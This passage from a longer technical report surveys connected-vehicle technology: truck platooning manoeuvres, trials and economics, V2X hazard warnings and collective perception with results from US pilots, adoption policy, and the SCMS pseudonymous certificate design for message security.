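- the distance between them is at least 20 metres and no more than a set maximum, from 50 to 200 metres in the simulations,
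- their speed ranges overlap by at least 10 kilometres an hour,
- the next waypoint is at least 5 kilometres away,
- the combined platoon would not be too long, and
- they are in the same lane or in neighbouring ones.

The joining vehicle then sends a request to the vehicle in front. If that vehicle accepts, its platoon stays in lane while the newcomer moves across to the tail, sending regular messages to confirm that the manoeuvre is still under way. The newcomer has about 20 seconds to get into lane before it must give up. Once in position, it reports that it is ready, waits for permission and closes the gap. A final pair of messages confirms that every vehicle that has joined recognises the new leader. In the simulations, the radio exchange took little time, and most of the delay came from driving into place.

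In their survey of coordination methods, Mariani and colleagues found no platooning based on negotiation and suggested that there may be little to negotiate. But there is at least something to negotiate when a truck joins a platoon, since either side can refuse. The speeds, the lane and the length of the platoon all affect whether joining is worthwhile.

A truck leaving a platoon first opens a normal gap in front, and the truck behind it does the same. The driver of the departing truck then takes over and changes lane, and the trucks behind accelerate to close up. If the leader leaves, the next truck has to lead or the platoon breaks up. Every change takes time and fuel, so a platoon is most worthwhile when its members share a long stretch of road.

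### Cars that cut in and messages that go missing

When a car moves into the gap between two trucks in a platoon, the truck behind it has to drop back, and the trucks following that one have to adjust. *Resilience in Platoons of Cooperative Heterogeneous Vehicles* (2023) simulates a car cutting into the middle of a platoon at less than the safe distance. In the simulation, the controller, with a separate safety program around it, made enough room for the car to merge safely.

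Real systems respond differently when a car enters the gap between trucks. The trucks on Interstate 70 in Ohio and Indiana adjust their speed, according to CDLLife's *INDOT, ODOT deploys pair of semi trucks using automated platooning technology*. On another pair of trucks in Ohio, the platooning mode switches off, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Switching off is simpler, but it returns control to the driver when the gap is shortest.

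Other vehicles are most likely to cut into a platoon near junctions. ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022), the closing brochure of a European project, reports that drivers entering a motorway at fairly low speed will merge into a long platoon, such as one with seven trucks. It recommends avoiding both long platoons and large time gaps near entries. A short gap discourages cars from cutting in but leaves less room for error if one does.

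Radio links seldom fail outright. More often they lose a few messages and then recover, which is harder to detect, and the trucks furthest from the leader are affected most. Hasan and colleagues argue that each truck should rate its communication with the leader and with the truck ahead as good, fair or poor, rather than simply working or broken, and change its controller or its gap to match. A truck might switch from keeping a fixed distance to cooperative cruise control, and from that to ordinary cruise control.

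A truck falling back from a 5-metre gap to the 29-metre gap of ordinary cruise control at 80 kilometres an hour must add 24 metres. If it drives 2 metres per second slower than the truck ahead, this takes 12 seconds, during which it is still too close to rely on radar alone. Hasan and colleagues therefore designed an emergency braking procedure that works at any point in this transition. The procedure must stop the lead truck before it hits an obstacle and keep each follower from hitting the truck in front. These aims conflict because gentle braking by the leader helps the followers but makes a collision with the obstacle more likely. So far they have tested the procedure only in simulation.

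### Platoons with and without a leader

In the centralised platoons that Mariani and colleagues describe, the members elect a leader, which sends the others a speed profile to follow. Having a leader makes it easier to keep a fixed distance between trucks, but the leader has to handle joining and leaving requests one at a time, its messages must reach the last truck, and the whole platoon depends on it.

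*Adaptive Decentralized Emergent-behavior based Platooning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sreenivasamurthy's University of California dissertation, proposes ADEPT, a platooning system with no leader. Designers of earlier leaderless systems listed the manoeuvres and wrote out the steps and messages for each. ADEPT instead starts from a small set of rules for how neighbouring vehicles interact, which are meant to produce joining, leaving and merging.

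A patent by Obraczka and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), *System and method for autonomously maneuvering vehicle nodes in a platoon*, describes a rule for setting each vehicle's speed. Each vehicle receives a neighbour's position at two successive moments and calculates the inverse of the gap, 1/gap, for both. It then combines the two values into one number. If that number is below a threshold, the vehicle drives faster than its neighbour, and if it is above the threshold, the vehicle drives slower. Using the inverse makes the rule more sensitive to changes in the gap when the vehicles are close together. When a gap shrinks from 50 metres to 40, its inverse rises by only 0.005, but when it shrinks from 10 metres to 5, the inverse rises by 0.1. The position messages also include the platoon's identifier and the sender's role in it.

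*Multi-Vehicle Merge in Adaptive Decentralized Emergent Behavior PlaTooning* (2023) reports simulations in which several vehicles merged at once with shorter delays and less radio traffic than in a centralised merge. *Adaptive Decentralized Emergent Behavior Based Autonomous Platooning* (2024) adds a simulator that models weight, friction and engine performance. In that simulator, the platoon was string stable, and a method for handling bends helped keep gaps at 99% of the intended distance. Both papers compare ADEPT with centralised platooning, so their results support removing the leader more than they support choosing emergent rules over scripted ones.

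It is also debatable how much of the group behaviour is emergent. No rule in ADEPT describes a complete merge, but a vehicle can hold the role of "joining member", so the designers had joining in mind. *Constraint-Driven Optimal Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) offers a purer example of emergence. It derives a control law that each vehicle applies for itself, and the conditions under which platooning is the right strategy. In a simulation of 136 vehicles entering and leaving a road by ramps, the vehicles formed platoons under this law.

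### Road tests from San Diego to Barcelona

In August 1997, the California PATH research programme ran a platoon of eight cars, about 6.5 metres apart, along some 12 kilometres of express lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego. The organisers had closed the lanes to other traffic and equipped the roadway with embedded magnets that the cars used for steering. The demonstration proved that the control problem could be solved, at least on a road prepared in this way.

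SARTRE, a European project that included Volvo, needed no special road. In 2012 a professional driver in a lead truck led another truck and three cars along a public motorway near Barcelona, among ordinary traffic. The vehicles covered 200 kilometres in a day at 85 kilometres an hour, with gaps of 6 metres, or about a quarter of a second. However, they all used the project's own equipment. A haulier needs a common standard to link trucks from different makers or to join up with another firm's truck on the road.

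ENSEMBLE set out to write one. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, led the project, which ran from June 2018 to March 2022 with 19 partners and a budget of 25 million euros. The teams first held nine test sessions with two to four trucks each, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe*. In September 2021, near Barcelona, trucks from seven manufacturers drove in one coordinated platoon for the first time, according to TNO's *Safer European roads thanks to breakthrough in truck platooning* (2021).

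ENSEMBLE defined two kinds of platoon. In the first, which the trucks demonstrated, every truck has a driver who stays responsible for driving, and the headway is about 1.5 seconds. In the second, only the lead truck has a driver, and the headway is 0.3 to 1.2 seconds. ENSEMBLE worked out the second kind only in theory.

At 80 kilometres an hour, a 1.5-second gap is 33 metres, more than five times the gap in SARTRE. ENSEMBLE got trucks of different makes to cooperate, but at a distance where cooperation saves little fuel. The project found that at least 15% of trucks in existing traffic already drive that close together, and that fuel use in the platoon was no better than in ordinary driving.

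### Fuel savings and the missing business case

Shorter gaps save fuel. Sreenivasamurthy's dissertation reports savings of up to 5% for the first vehicle and 10% for the follower. The first vehicle benefits because the one behind it reduces the suction at its tail. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season 2023* cites joint Canadian and American tests in which a platoon of three trucks saved between 5.2% and 7.8% overall on a track, where no other vehicles cut in between the trucks.

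The best recent figures from real traffic come from the Interstate 70 trucks. Bremer and Failla's *Driving Change*, a 2025 presentation by the state agency DriveOhio and the haulier EASE Logistics, reports an average of 8.88 miles per gallon with platooning and 7.86 without. That is 11.5% less fuel per mile.

The comparison is not controlled. Only 63% of the route lies on the interstate, and the drivers platooned for almost half the miles of a trip. If the miles without platooning include more junctions, slower roads or heavier traffic, the trucks would have used more fuel on them anyway. Even if platooning accounts for the whole 11.5% saving, a saving of that size on almost half the distance is under 6% for the trip.

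Daimler, the largest truck maker to test platoons in America, gave up on them in January 2019. The company had found that fuel savings were smaller than expected even in perfect conditions, and that trucks lost some of those savings whenever the platoon disconnected and they had to accelerate to rejoin it. New American long-distance trucks were already highly streamlined, so platooning had less drag to remove. Daimler saw no business case for its customers and moved its investment to self-driving trucks.

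Peloton Technology, a Californian start-up, built its business on pairs of trucks with a driver in each cab. In 2019 it announced a version with nobody driving the second truck, and in 2021 it closed. The change of plan makes sense given the cost of a trip. On the Interstate 70 figures, a truck saves about a gallon and a half of diesel over 100 miles of platooning. At four dollars a gallon, that is six dollars, a small fraction of what the second driver earns in the same time. In Europe, ENSEMBLE's economists similarly found a direct business case for fleet owners only if the following trucks have no drivers.

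The law was a smaller obstacle. Many American states had rules against following too closely, but Utah exempted platoons in 2015, and by 2018 sixteen US jurisdictions had authorised them, according to CEI's *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning, 2018 Edition* (2018).

### Platoons in 2025 and 2026

The Interstate 70 project fairly represents the current state of platooning with two drivers. In April 2025 a pair of EASE trucks began hauling commercial freight between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis, using equipment from the defence company Kratos. The driver of the lead truck controls the speed and direction of the second, though a professional driver sits at the wheel of each, according to *Ohio and Indiana Deploy Partially Automated Trucks on I-70*. Purple lights on the cabs show other motorists when the trucks are linked. DriveOhio (2025) reported that by July the pair had made nearly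 50 deliveries and driven more than 2,700 miles in platooning mode.

The same project then turned to technology that does not require one truck to follow another. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) describes the next deployment, in March 2026, of three trucks with emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. In May, CCJ's *Ohio brokerage partners with Einride to deploy autonomous electric trucks* (2026) reported an extension to driverless electric trucks without cabs, running between EASE warehouses in Marysville, Ohio.

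Kratos is still developing platoons and is working towards removing the driver from the following truck. In 2026 a human-driven truck led an automated one from Charlotte, North Carolina, to San Diego with equipment for a motor race, according to Truck News' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment*. A safety rider sat in the follower, so the trip did not yet reduce labour costs.

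In Japan in 2021, three trucks drove along the Shin-Tomei Expressway at 80 kilometres an hour, about 9 metres apart, with nobody in the driver's seats of the second and third. Japanese efforts have since shifted towards trucks that drive individually, and in March 2025 the authorities began giving automated trucks priority in one lane of the same expressway on weekday nights. In China, the automated-driving company Pony.ai is pursuing convoys in which one driver leads several driverless trucks.

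A convoy with one driver saves most of the wages and leaves the hardest decisions to a person. But a truck that can drive itself without a convoy saves all the wages and doesn't have to wait for a partner. Volvo Autonomous Solutions already carries freight in Texas on self-driving trucks with safety drivers aboard. According to FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027*, the company plans to remove those drivers in the first quarter of 2027 and to have more than 300 automated trucks by the end of that year. If that works, driverless followers will be much less useful as a step toward full automation, and the case for platooning will again depend on saving fuel and road space.

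### Finding a partner when few vehicles are equipped

Both of those benefits depend on the penetration rate, the share of vehicles on a road that have the technology. If one vehicle in ten is connected and they are scattered at random, the chance that the vehicle directly ahead of a connected one is also connected is one in ten, and the chance that the next two both are is one in a hundred. Ghiro and colleagues estimate that about 3 million vehicles in Europe, roughly one car in a hundred, have a suitable direct radio.

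Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, propose two ways for a connected vehicle to platoon when few others are connected. It can use signals from a connected vehicle further ahead when the one directly in front is unconnected, or it can change lane to get behind a connected vehicle. If one vehicle in ten is connected, the chance that at least one of the next two is connected is 19%, nearly double the chance for the next vehicle alone. In their simulations, these measures increased platooning by up to 24% and cut fuel use by 7%, and using signals from further ahead helped even when only 10% of vehicles were connected.

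The follower also has to identify which vehicle is sending the messages it receives. Satellite positioning can be wrong by 1 to 4 metres, enough to place a vehicle in the next lane, and a truck that matched its braking to a vehicle in another lane would be in danger. Mu and colleagues therefore have the follower compare the positions and speeds it receives by radio with its own radar measurements several times in a row before it accepts the match. This check catches accidental errors but may not catch forged messages.

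Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles*, also count unconnected vehicles as members of the platoon. Connected automated vehicles track the unconnected ones with sensors and broadcast their movements. An unconnected vehicle can take any position except first or last. Including these vehicles makes platoons much easier to form, but the researchers found that without restrictions, platoons grew quickly and passed on larger disturbances. They trained a program to decide how platoons should form, balancing road capacity against traffic stability, and it damped the disturbances in simulation.

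The simulated road has a single lane and no ramps, messages arrive without delay, and platoons form and dissolve instantly. These assumptions exclude cut-ins, lost messages and the time needed to close a gap, the problems that eliminated most of the savings in earlier platoons.

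## Sharing hazard warnings and what each vehicle sees

Trucks that have arranged to travel as a platoon exchange messages with each other. Vehicles can also send messages to others without any such arrangement, to warn of a hazard or share what their sensors detect. These messages are most useful when the approaching driver can't see the danger, such as a patch of ice just beyond a bend.

A car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour stops in about 35 metres when it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 247 metres. The driver therefore needs to know about the ice before reaching it. If a warning persuades the driver to slow to 40 kilometres an hour beforehand, the car can stop on the ice in 62 metres.

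### From a slipping wheel to a warning

The first car to brake on an icy road detects the ice through its wheels. The anti-lock braking system measures how fast each wheel turns, and a wheel that slows much more sharply than the car has lost its grip. The car's software can then compose an event warning, which a vehicle sends only when something has happened. The European version, the decentralised environmental notification message, gives the type of hazard as a code, along with its position, the time, and how long the warning stays valid. Road authorities and map companies use other formats, so the SRTI Working Group's *Safety related message sets* (2025) matches the codes in each format to the European Union's official hazard categories.

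The warning can travel by direct radio or through a server. With direct radio, another vehicle can forward the message if the approaching car is out of range or the hillside inside the bend blocks the signal. Volvo uses a server. When a Volvo detects a slippery road or its driver switches on the hazard lights, the car reports this over the mobile network, and the server alerts other Volvos nearby.

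Warnings can fail at this stage for ordinary reasons. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024) summarises three large American trials, in Wyoming, New York and Tampa, Florida. In Wyoming, box trailers blocked the trucks' own radio signals until installers moved the antennas to the side mirrors. In Tampa, interference from one amateur radio operator cut data uploads by up to half. In New York, tall buildings interfered with satellite positioning, and the American standard requires a vehicle to stop transmitting when it can't determine its position.

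A car that receives the warning has to work out whether the hazard is on its route. This relevance check compares positions and directions of travel, and it often goes wrong. Lam, Chupp and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications*, evaluated the Tampa trial for the Volpe Center, a federal research centre. They had data on 133 warnings about a vehicle approaching on a crossing road, and in 68 of these the other vehicle was on a bridge above or a road below. Of 259 forward collision warnings, 161 concerned a vehicle in a neighbouring lane. Lam and colleagues recommended accounting for differences in height and heading. Telling lanes apart is harder because of errors in satellite positioning.

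If the hazard is relevant, the car alerts the driver. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* cites a simulator experiment with 30 people in which warnings 5 to 8 seconds before a collision helped most. At 80 kilometres an hour, a car travels 111 to 178 metres in that time. Direct radio can reach that far, and a delay of a few tenths of a second at a server hardly matters. In a separate experiment with 80 people, false warnings made the system less effective. Drivers tolerated an unnecessary warning more readily if they could understand the reason.

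The car could also brake by itself. A study of 89 crashes, summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, concluded that connected-vehicle technology would help most if the car braked heavily without waiting for the driver. But a car that braked hard for a vehicle on a bridge overhead would be a hazard. Automatic braking therefore needs a far more reliable way to check that a warning applies to the car than a dashboard light does.

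### Sharing everything in view

An event warning depends on a vehicle detecting something unusual. With collective perception, vehicles and roadside sensors continuously share what they detect, so each has information about objects it can't detect itself. Under the European standard, a car broadcasts a collective perception message one to ten times a second, listing the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it. A pedestrian with no equipment can't send a message but can still appear in the list.

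Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) give the size of each part of the message in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*. Each object takes 13 bytes. The headers, the sender's details and the usual security data add 137 bytes, so a message listing 12 objects takes 293 bytes. A 300-byte message sent ten times a second uses 24 kbit/s (300 × 8 × 10 = 24,000 bits per second).

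The car could send its raw sensor readings instead. A lidar scan of 100,000 points, at 16 bytes each and ten scans a second, comes to 128 Mbit/s, more than 5,000 times as much. The first radio standard for cars has a top rate of 27 Mbit/s, and its successor reaches 200 Mbit/s. With either standard, all the cars in range share the channel.

Processed features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes when turning raw readings into a list of objects, are a compromise. Their size depends on the neural network. For example, a grid of 100 by 100 cells with 16 one-byte numbers in each would take 12.8 Mbit/s at ten grids a second.

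| What the car sends | Example data rate | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | 128 Mbit/s | The receiver can combine faint traces from several cars | One car can overload the channel |
| Processed features | 12.8 Mbit/s | Some of the fine detail survives | Sender and receiver need compatible neural networks |
| List of objects | 24 kbit/s | It fits existing radios and works between makes | Anything the sender failed to recognise is missing |

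The choice between sharing sensor data and sharing lists of detected objects matters most when each car has only weak evidence. If two cars each get a few laser points from a child behind a hedge, both may leave the child off their lists, even though the combined points might be enough to recognise one. Current standards use lists of objects because nothing else fits within the radio channel's capacity when many cars are sending.

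The receiver then has to merge lists that may disagree. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) does this for a roundabout in a partly virtual test. It divides the scene into cells, estimates the probability that each one is occupied, and gives less weight to unreliable data. Suppose that a cell is as likely to be occupied as empty, and that a car is four times as likely to report an object there when the cell is occupied as when it is empty. One report raises the probability of occupation to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. This calculation works only if the reports are independent. If the second car is repeating what it heard from the first, the receiver counts the same evidence twice.

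When every car reports everything, the messages also crowd one another out. Todisco and colleagues simulated a congested six-lane motorway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, each sending lists based on objects that a real car had recorded in Palo Alto, California. Complete lists every 100 milliseconds gave nearby cars the most useful information, but reception fell off quickly with distance. More distant cars received information more steadily when messages were sent every 200 milliseconds and limited to 400 bytes (about 20 objects at the sizes above), with the most valuable objects included first. The congestion emerges even though each car follows a sensible rule, and a car that sends less gains little unless the others do the same.

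A draft revision of the European standard from early 2026 also puts the most valuable objects first, so value has to be defined. In the simulation, an object's value depended only on its distance from the sender and fell to zero at 50 metres. This definition ignores whether the receiver can already see the object, which would make it hardly worth sending. Todisco and colleagues accept that the definition needs more work.

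### A message against a camera in the cloud

*CADET* (Sharma, Wang and Srivastava, 2026) compares braking in response to a message with braking in response to what a camera detects. The test platform, also called CADET, connects a driving simulator to computers in different places and adds realistic network delays. In the main experiment, one simulated car followed another, and the car in front made an emergency stop. Sharma and colleagues set 10 metres, about two car lengths, as the smallest safe gap.

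In one version, the leader sent the follower a braking message by direct radio, with a typical delay of 20 milliseconds and a maximum of 50. In the other, called "perception-only", the follower sent its camera images to a cloud server, which ran a neural network to detect the car ahead. The network delay was typically 30 milliseconds and reached 100 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases. The image analysis added another 30 to 50 milliseconds.

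When the follower relied on the camera, it kept a safe gap at 20 miles an hour, but at 40 and 60 it came within 10 metres of the leader before it began to brake. When it relied on the message, it stayed more than 12 metres away even at the higher speeds. Sharma and colleagues also tried five sizes of neural network. When network delays were long, the larger ones led to collisions despite being more accurate, because they took longer to run. The follower that received messages never crashed.

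A car at 60 miles an hour covers 4 metres in 150 milliseconds, so delay alone could account for much of the difference. But ordinary automated cars analyse their images on board, which removes the network delay, and many also have radar to measure how fast they are closing on the car ahead. The experiment is therefore good evidence against sending urgent image analysis to a distant server, but weak evidence that a car with its own computer and sensors needs messages. Messages would still let such a car start braking earlier, just as they do for a truck in a platoon.

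In another CADET experiment, which bears more directly on collective perception, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a truck in front of a car travelling at 20 miles an hour. The car's own camera gave enough time to brake in clear weather, but in poor visibility the typical safety margin fell below zero. A roadside camera with a view behind the truck kept the margin positive in all conditions. However, the roadside computer slowed down as more vehicles used it, so the protection would weaken as the junction got busier. With 5 to 10 extra users, the computer took more than 100 milliseconds per image.

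### Results from public roads

Volvo introduced its hazard-light and slippery-road alerts in Sweden and Norway in 2016 and later extended them across Europe, according to Volvo Cars' *Volvo models across Europe to warn each other of slippery roads*. The alerts work only between cars that have the function and whose owners have agreed to share data, according to Volvo Cars' *Connected Safety*. Volvo Cars has since added accident reports from Denmark's traffic management centre, so a driver there can receive a warning even if no other Volvo has passed the scene. The claim in Volvo's announcement that sharing data can help avoid accidents is plausible but isn't a measured result.

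Data for Road Safety, a European exchange that grew out of a ministers' meeting in Amsterdam in 2017, extends the idea beyond one make. Carmakers such as Ford and Mercedes share hazard data with road authorities and map companies. Intertraffic's *Connected vehicle safety* lists the eight kinds of hazard it covers:

- slippery roads
- people or animals on the road
- obstacles or debris
- unprotected accident scenes
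- short-term roadworks
- poor visibility
- wrong-way drivers
- unmanaged road blockages

The exchange seems to produce good data. *Exchange of operationally valuable and safety critical data within ecosystems* (2024), by Finland's traffic management company Fintraffic, ranks one carmaker's slippery-road warnings among the most valuable data available. Intertraffic reports that such warnings correlate with weather records and that some members have responded to accidents faster. ERTICO's *Data for Road Safety publishes its first impact report* describes results from Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Finland, Austria and Britain. None of these sources establishes how many crashes the warnings have prevented, which would require a comparison with similar drivers who did not get them.

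The Tampa trial did make such a comparison. Between March 2019 and June 2020, more than 800 cars carried equipment that either displayed warnings or only logged when it would have given them. Lam and colleagues compared how drivers behaved in the two cases. Only 85 of the 259 forward collision warnings were valid, meaning that the other vehicle was in the car's path. In the matched cases, drivers who saw a warning braked after 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for those who did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. The brake measurements covered only seven matched groups, so the trial could have missed even a worthwhile benefit.

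The trial also warned drivers who were going too fast down an exit ramp. A comparison of 232 silent warnings with 352 displayed ones again found no significant difference in how drivers responded. This result is stronger evidence against the warnings because it is based on so many cases. Alerts about hard braking further ahead were more accurate, with 15 of 16 valid, but they were far too rare for the trial to measure an effect. In a survey summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, 39 to 49% of those who had received a collision warning thought it had helped them, though most had also received unnecessary ones.

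*Limited Analysis of the Wyoming Department of Transportation Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety* (Chupp, Lam and Najm, 2022) found that 67% of forward collision warnings in the pilot were valid under a looser test, which asked only whether the two vehicles were getting closer. In 30% of the valid cases, the vehicle stopped gaining on the one ahead within 10 seconds. The pilot recorded no period without warnings, so nobody can tell how many of those drivers would have slowed down anyway.

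The department's own summary is much more favourable. It reports that Wyoming drivers slowed within 3 seconds of a collision warning in 85% of cases. This is compatible with the 30% figure, because a driver can slow a little and still be gaining on the vehicle ahead. It also reports that the Tampa system correctly warned 14 drivers against entering a road the wrong way. Lam and colleagues examined 359 wrong-way alerts by hand and saw no driver change course after any of them.

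The best figures come from New York, where the city equipped about 3,000 of its own vehicles. Warnings cut red-light running by 41% and unsafe lane changes by 46%, and curve warnings lowered average speeds by 8.75 miles an hour. The red-light and curve warnings work without another equipped car nearby. In Tampa, each car was in contact with other equipped cars for an average of 86.6 minutes over the whole trial, or roughly 11 seconds a day.

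Tests of collective perception mostly measure how many objects a car detects rather than how many crashes it avoids. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) presents results in which cars relying on their own sensors never detected every object around them, while sharing information extended detection well beyond the range of those sensors. The size of the benefit is uncertain. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) examined three sets of test data, one simulated and two recorded on real roads. When a car had few connected vehicles nearby, roadside sensors at first appeared to help 17 times as much as other cars did. With a broader selection of test data, this fell to less than four times as much.

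### Too few equipped vehicles

If a share p of vehicles have compatible radios, the chance that two vehicles picked at random can communicate is p². On one large American road corridor, about 6% of vehicles were connected, according to *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*. At that level, 0.36% of pairs can communicate. A quarter of pairs can communicate once half of all vehicles have radios, and half of pairs can once 71% of vehicles have them. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay for a radio until many others have done so.

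Collective perception eases this problem because the hazard doesn't need a radio. If ten vehicles can see a pedestrian and 6% of vehicles are equipped, the chance that at least one of the ten can report the pedestrian is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. The approaching car still needs a radio to receive the report, so the chance of a successful warning is 6% of 46%, or 2.8%. That is low, but nearly eight times the figure for a random pair. A roadside unit does better, since it is always there and only the approaching car needs equipment. Sending warnings through servers also helps, because many cars already have a mobile connection.

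If equipped vehicles are split evenly between two radio systems that can't exchange messages, the share of vehicle pairs that can communicate falls from p² to p²/2. Todisco and colleagues report that more than 2 million cars with Wi-Fi-based radios have been sold in Europe, while China and the United States are choosing cellular radios. It is still unclear whether those two countries will use the 4G or 5G version.

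A mandate would solve the problem by raising p for every new car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed one in January 2017 and withdrew it in November 2023. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for vehicles to Wi-Fi and similar uses, and decided to phase out the older, Wi-Fi-based vehicle radio. In November 2024, it adopted final rules for cellular V2X in the remaining 30 megahertz and gave users of the older radio two years to stop using it. All three American trials had used the older radio, and Wyoming later replaced its equipment.

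American policy now relies on grants and roadside equipment. The national plan puts active projects at about 200 million dollars and aims to equip a quarter of the junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. India is considering a requirement for vehicles, with draft rules on fitting V2X equipment and a consultation in 2026. China reserved a band for cellular V2X in 2018.

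Europe has no mandate for direct radio either. In 2019 its member states rejected a Commission proposal that would have favoured the Wi-Fi-based system. The Commission is now revising its 2013 rules on sharing safety information, according to TML's *Safety-related traffic information*. The strongest pressure on carmakers currently comes from Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety. Since January 2026 a car has had to share hazard data to score highly for driving assistance. Euro NCAP (2025) accepts both servers and direct radio, though it recommends the Data for Road Safety exchange, according to Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP partners with data firm to introduce live hazard warnings*. The sharing must be standard on every car of the model, without a subscription, and the car must also use other makers' data. A rating can be nearly as effective as a law. Euro NCAP began giving points for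 automatic emergency braking in 2014, and within a few years almost every new car had it, well before any law required it.

### Whether automated cars need it

Todisco and colleagues consider cooperation between vehicles essential because even the most sophisticated automated car can sense its surroundings only from its own position. Better cameras or lidar won't let it see through a truck. On this view, governments should push for wide adoption because buyers won't bring it about on their own.

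Others answer that an automated car has to be safe without messages. For decades it will share the road with old cars, cyclists and fallen branches that send no messages, and radio links sometimes fail. So it must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, and it can then manage without warnings about what lies beyond. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without depending on messages from other vehicles, which supports this position.

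The second argument is the stronger one on whether automated cars can do without V2X, but messages could still improve safety. Stopping within the visible distance requires knowing how well the road will grip. With 60 metres of visible road, a car could travel at 104 kilometres an hour and still stop in time on a dry surface, ignoring reaction time, but at only 39 on ice. Sensors can miss a thin layer of ice, especially beyond a bend. A car that has just slid on it has direct evidence, and its warning could help even a very capable automated car.

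A car can get this benefit without relying on messages if it treats them only as a reason for extra caution. With only 6% of vehicles connected, the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the road is clear. A car that slows down when it receives a warning, but doesn't speed up when it receives none, is no worse off when the radio fails. The same rule limits the harm from a false warning but can't prevent it entirely, because a car that brakes hard for an imaginary hazard may be hit from behind.

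## Deciding which messages to believe

False warnings can come from a vandal or from a car with a broken part, and a vehicle that receives one has a fraction of a second to decide whether to act on it. The vehicle has usually had no previous contact with the sender. If every message included the sender's number plate, the police could trace anyone who sent false ones, but anybody with a few radio receivers could also record where each car goes. In the United States, the Security Credential Management System (SCMS) addresses this by letting a vehicle check that a message comes from approved equipment without revealing whose equipment it is.

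A partnership of carmakers developed the system with the US Department of Transportation (USDOT). *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the design, which at full scale would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles. Several companies now run commercial versions, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024).

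### Signing without a name

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers called keys. The car keeps the private key in secure hardware and gives out the public one. It computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If someone changes a single digit on the way, the check fails. The sender also supplies a certificate, a short statement from an authority confirming that the public key belongs to approved equipment. Receivers ignore messages that lack a valid certificate.

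A new radio unit gets its first certificate, called an enrolment certificate, in a secure setting after its model has passed certification. USDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* compares this certificate to a passport. The unit uses it to apply for pseudonym certificates and signs safety messages with those, never with the enrolment certificate. According to USDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Technical Primer*, pseudonym certificates contain nothing that identifies a person or equipment.

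An early trial used a new pseudonym certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 per car. Most people drive for less than an hour a day, so more than 95% of the certificates would go unused, and a three-year supply would take up too much memory. Brecht and colleagues recommend at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week, or about 1,040 a year. The car switches between them, for instance every five minutes. This makes it very hard for someone who picks up messages in two distant places to tell that they came from the same car, although someone with receivers along the whole route can still follow it by joining up the reported positions.

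The car doesn't have to send a thousand keys to get a thousand certificates. It picks a secret number a and sends A = aG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Calculating aG from a is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get from aG back to a. The car also sends a function f that gives a different number for each certificate n. The organisation that handles the request can then work out as many public keys as it needs,

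A + f(n)G

while only the car can work out the matching private keys, a + f(n).

### Splitting the records

A single organisation that issued all these certificates could track every car in the country. The designers therefore divided the work so that at least two organisations would have to collude to learn anything useful for tracking.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it can't tell by itself |
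|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which device is asking for certificates | What the certificates contain |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | What each certificate contains | Which device gets it, or which certificates belong together |
| Two linkage authorities | One half each of a code hidden in every certificate | The whole code |
| Misbehaviour authority | Which certificates other vehicles have complained about | Which device they belong to |

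The registration authority breaks each car's application into single requests and shuffles them with those of other cars. In the test version, it waits until it has 10,000 requests or a day has passed, whichever comes first. The certificate authority makes the certificates and encrypts each one for the car, so the registration authority can't open the packets it delivers. The certificate authority also adds a random value to every public key so that the registration authority, which helped calculate the keys, can't recognise them when cars later broadcast them. A separate relay hides the car's network address, which might reveal its location.

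### Finding one sender among the pseudonyms

Vehicles forward suspicious messages to the misbehaviour authority. If the authority gets complaints about ten certificates, it needs to know whether they belong to ten devices or one, but the rest of the system is designed to hide which certificates belong to the same device.

The way round this is the code in each certificate. Each linkage authority starts with a secret random number for every device and calculates a new one each week from the last. In outline,

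s(i) = H(s(i − 1))

where s(i) is the secret for week i and H is a one-way function, easy to calculate forwards and infeasible to reverse. From the week's secret, each authority derives a half-code for every certificate. The certificate carries the two halves combined bit by bit, with a 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Knowing one half reveals nothing about the result.

During an investigation, the misbehaviour authority can ask a linkage authority whether two certificates belong to the same device and get a yes or a no. Brecht and colleagues recommend that the misbehaviour authority sign each request, that the authorities receiving the requests limit how many they answer, and that auditors check the records. If the misbehaviour authority concludes that a device is misbehaving, the linkage authorities release the device's two secrets for the current week, and the misbehaviour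 authority publishes them on a revocation list. Any vehicle with the list can work out the device's codes for this week and every later one, and ignore its messages. Because H can't be reversed, nobody can use the list to identify certificates from earlier weeks, so the driver's older trips stay private.

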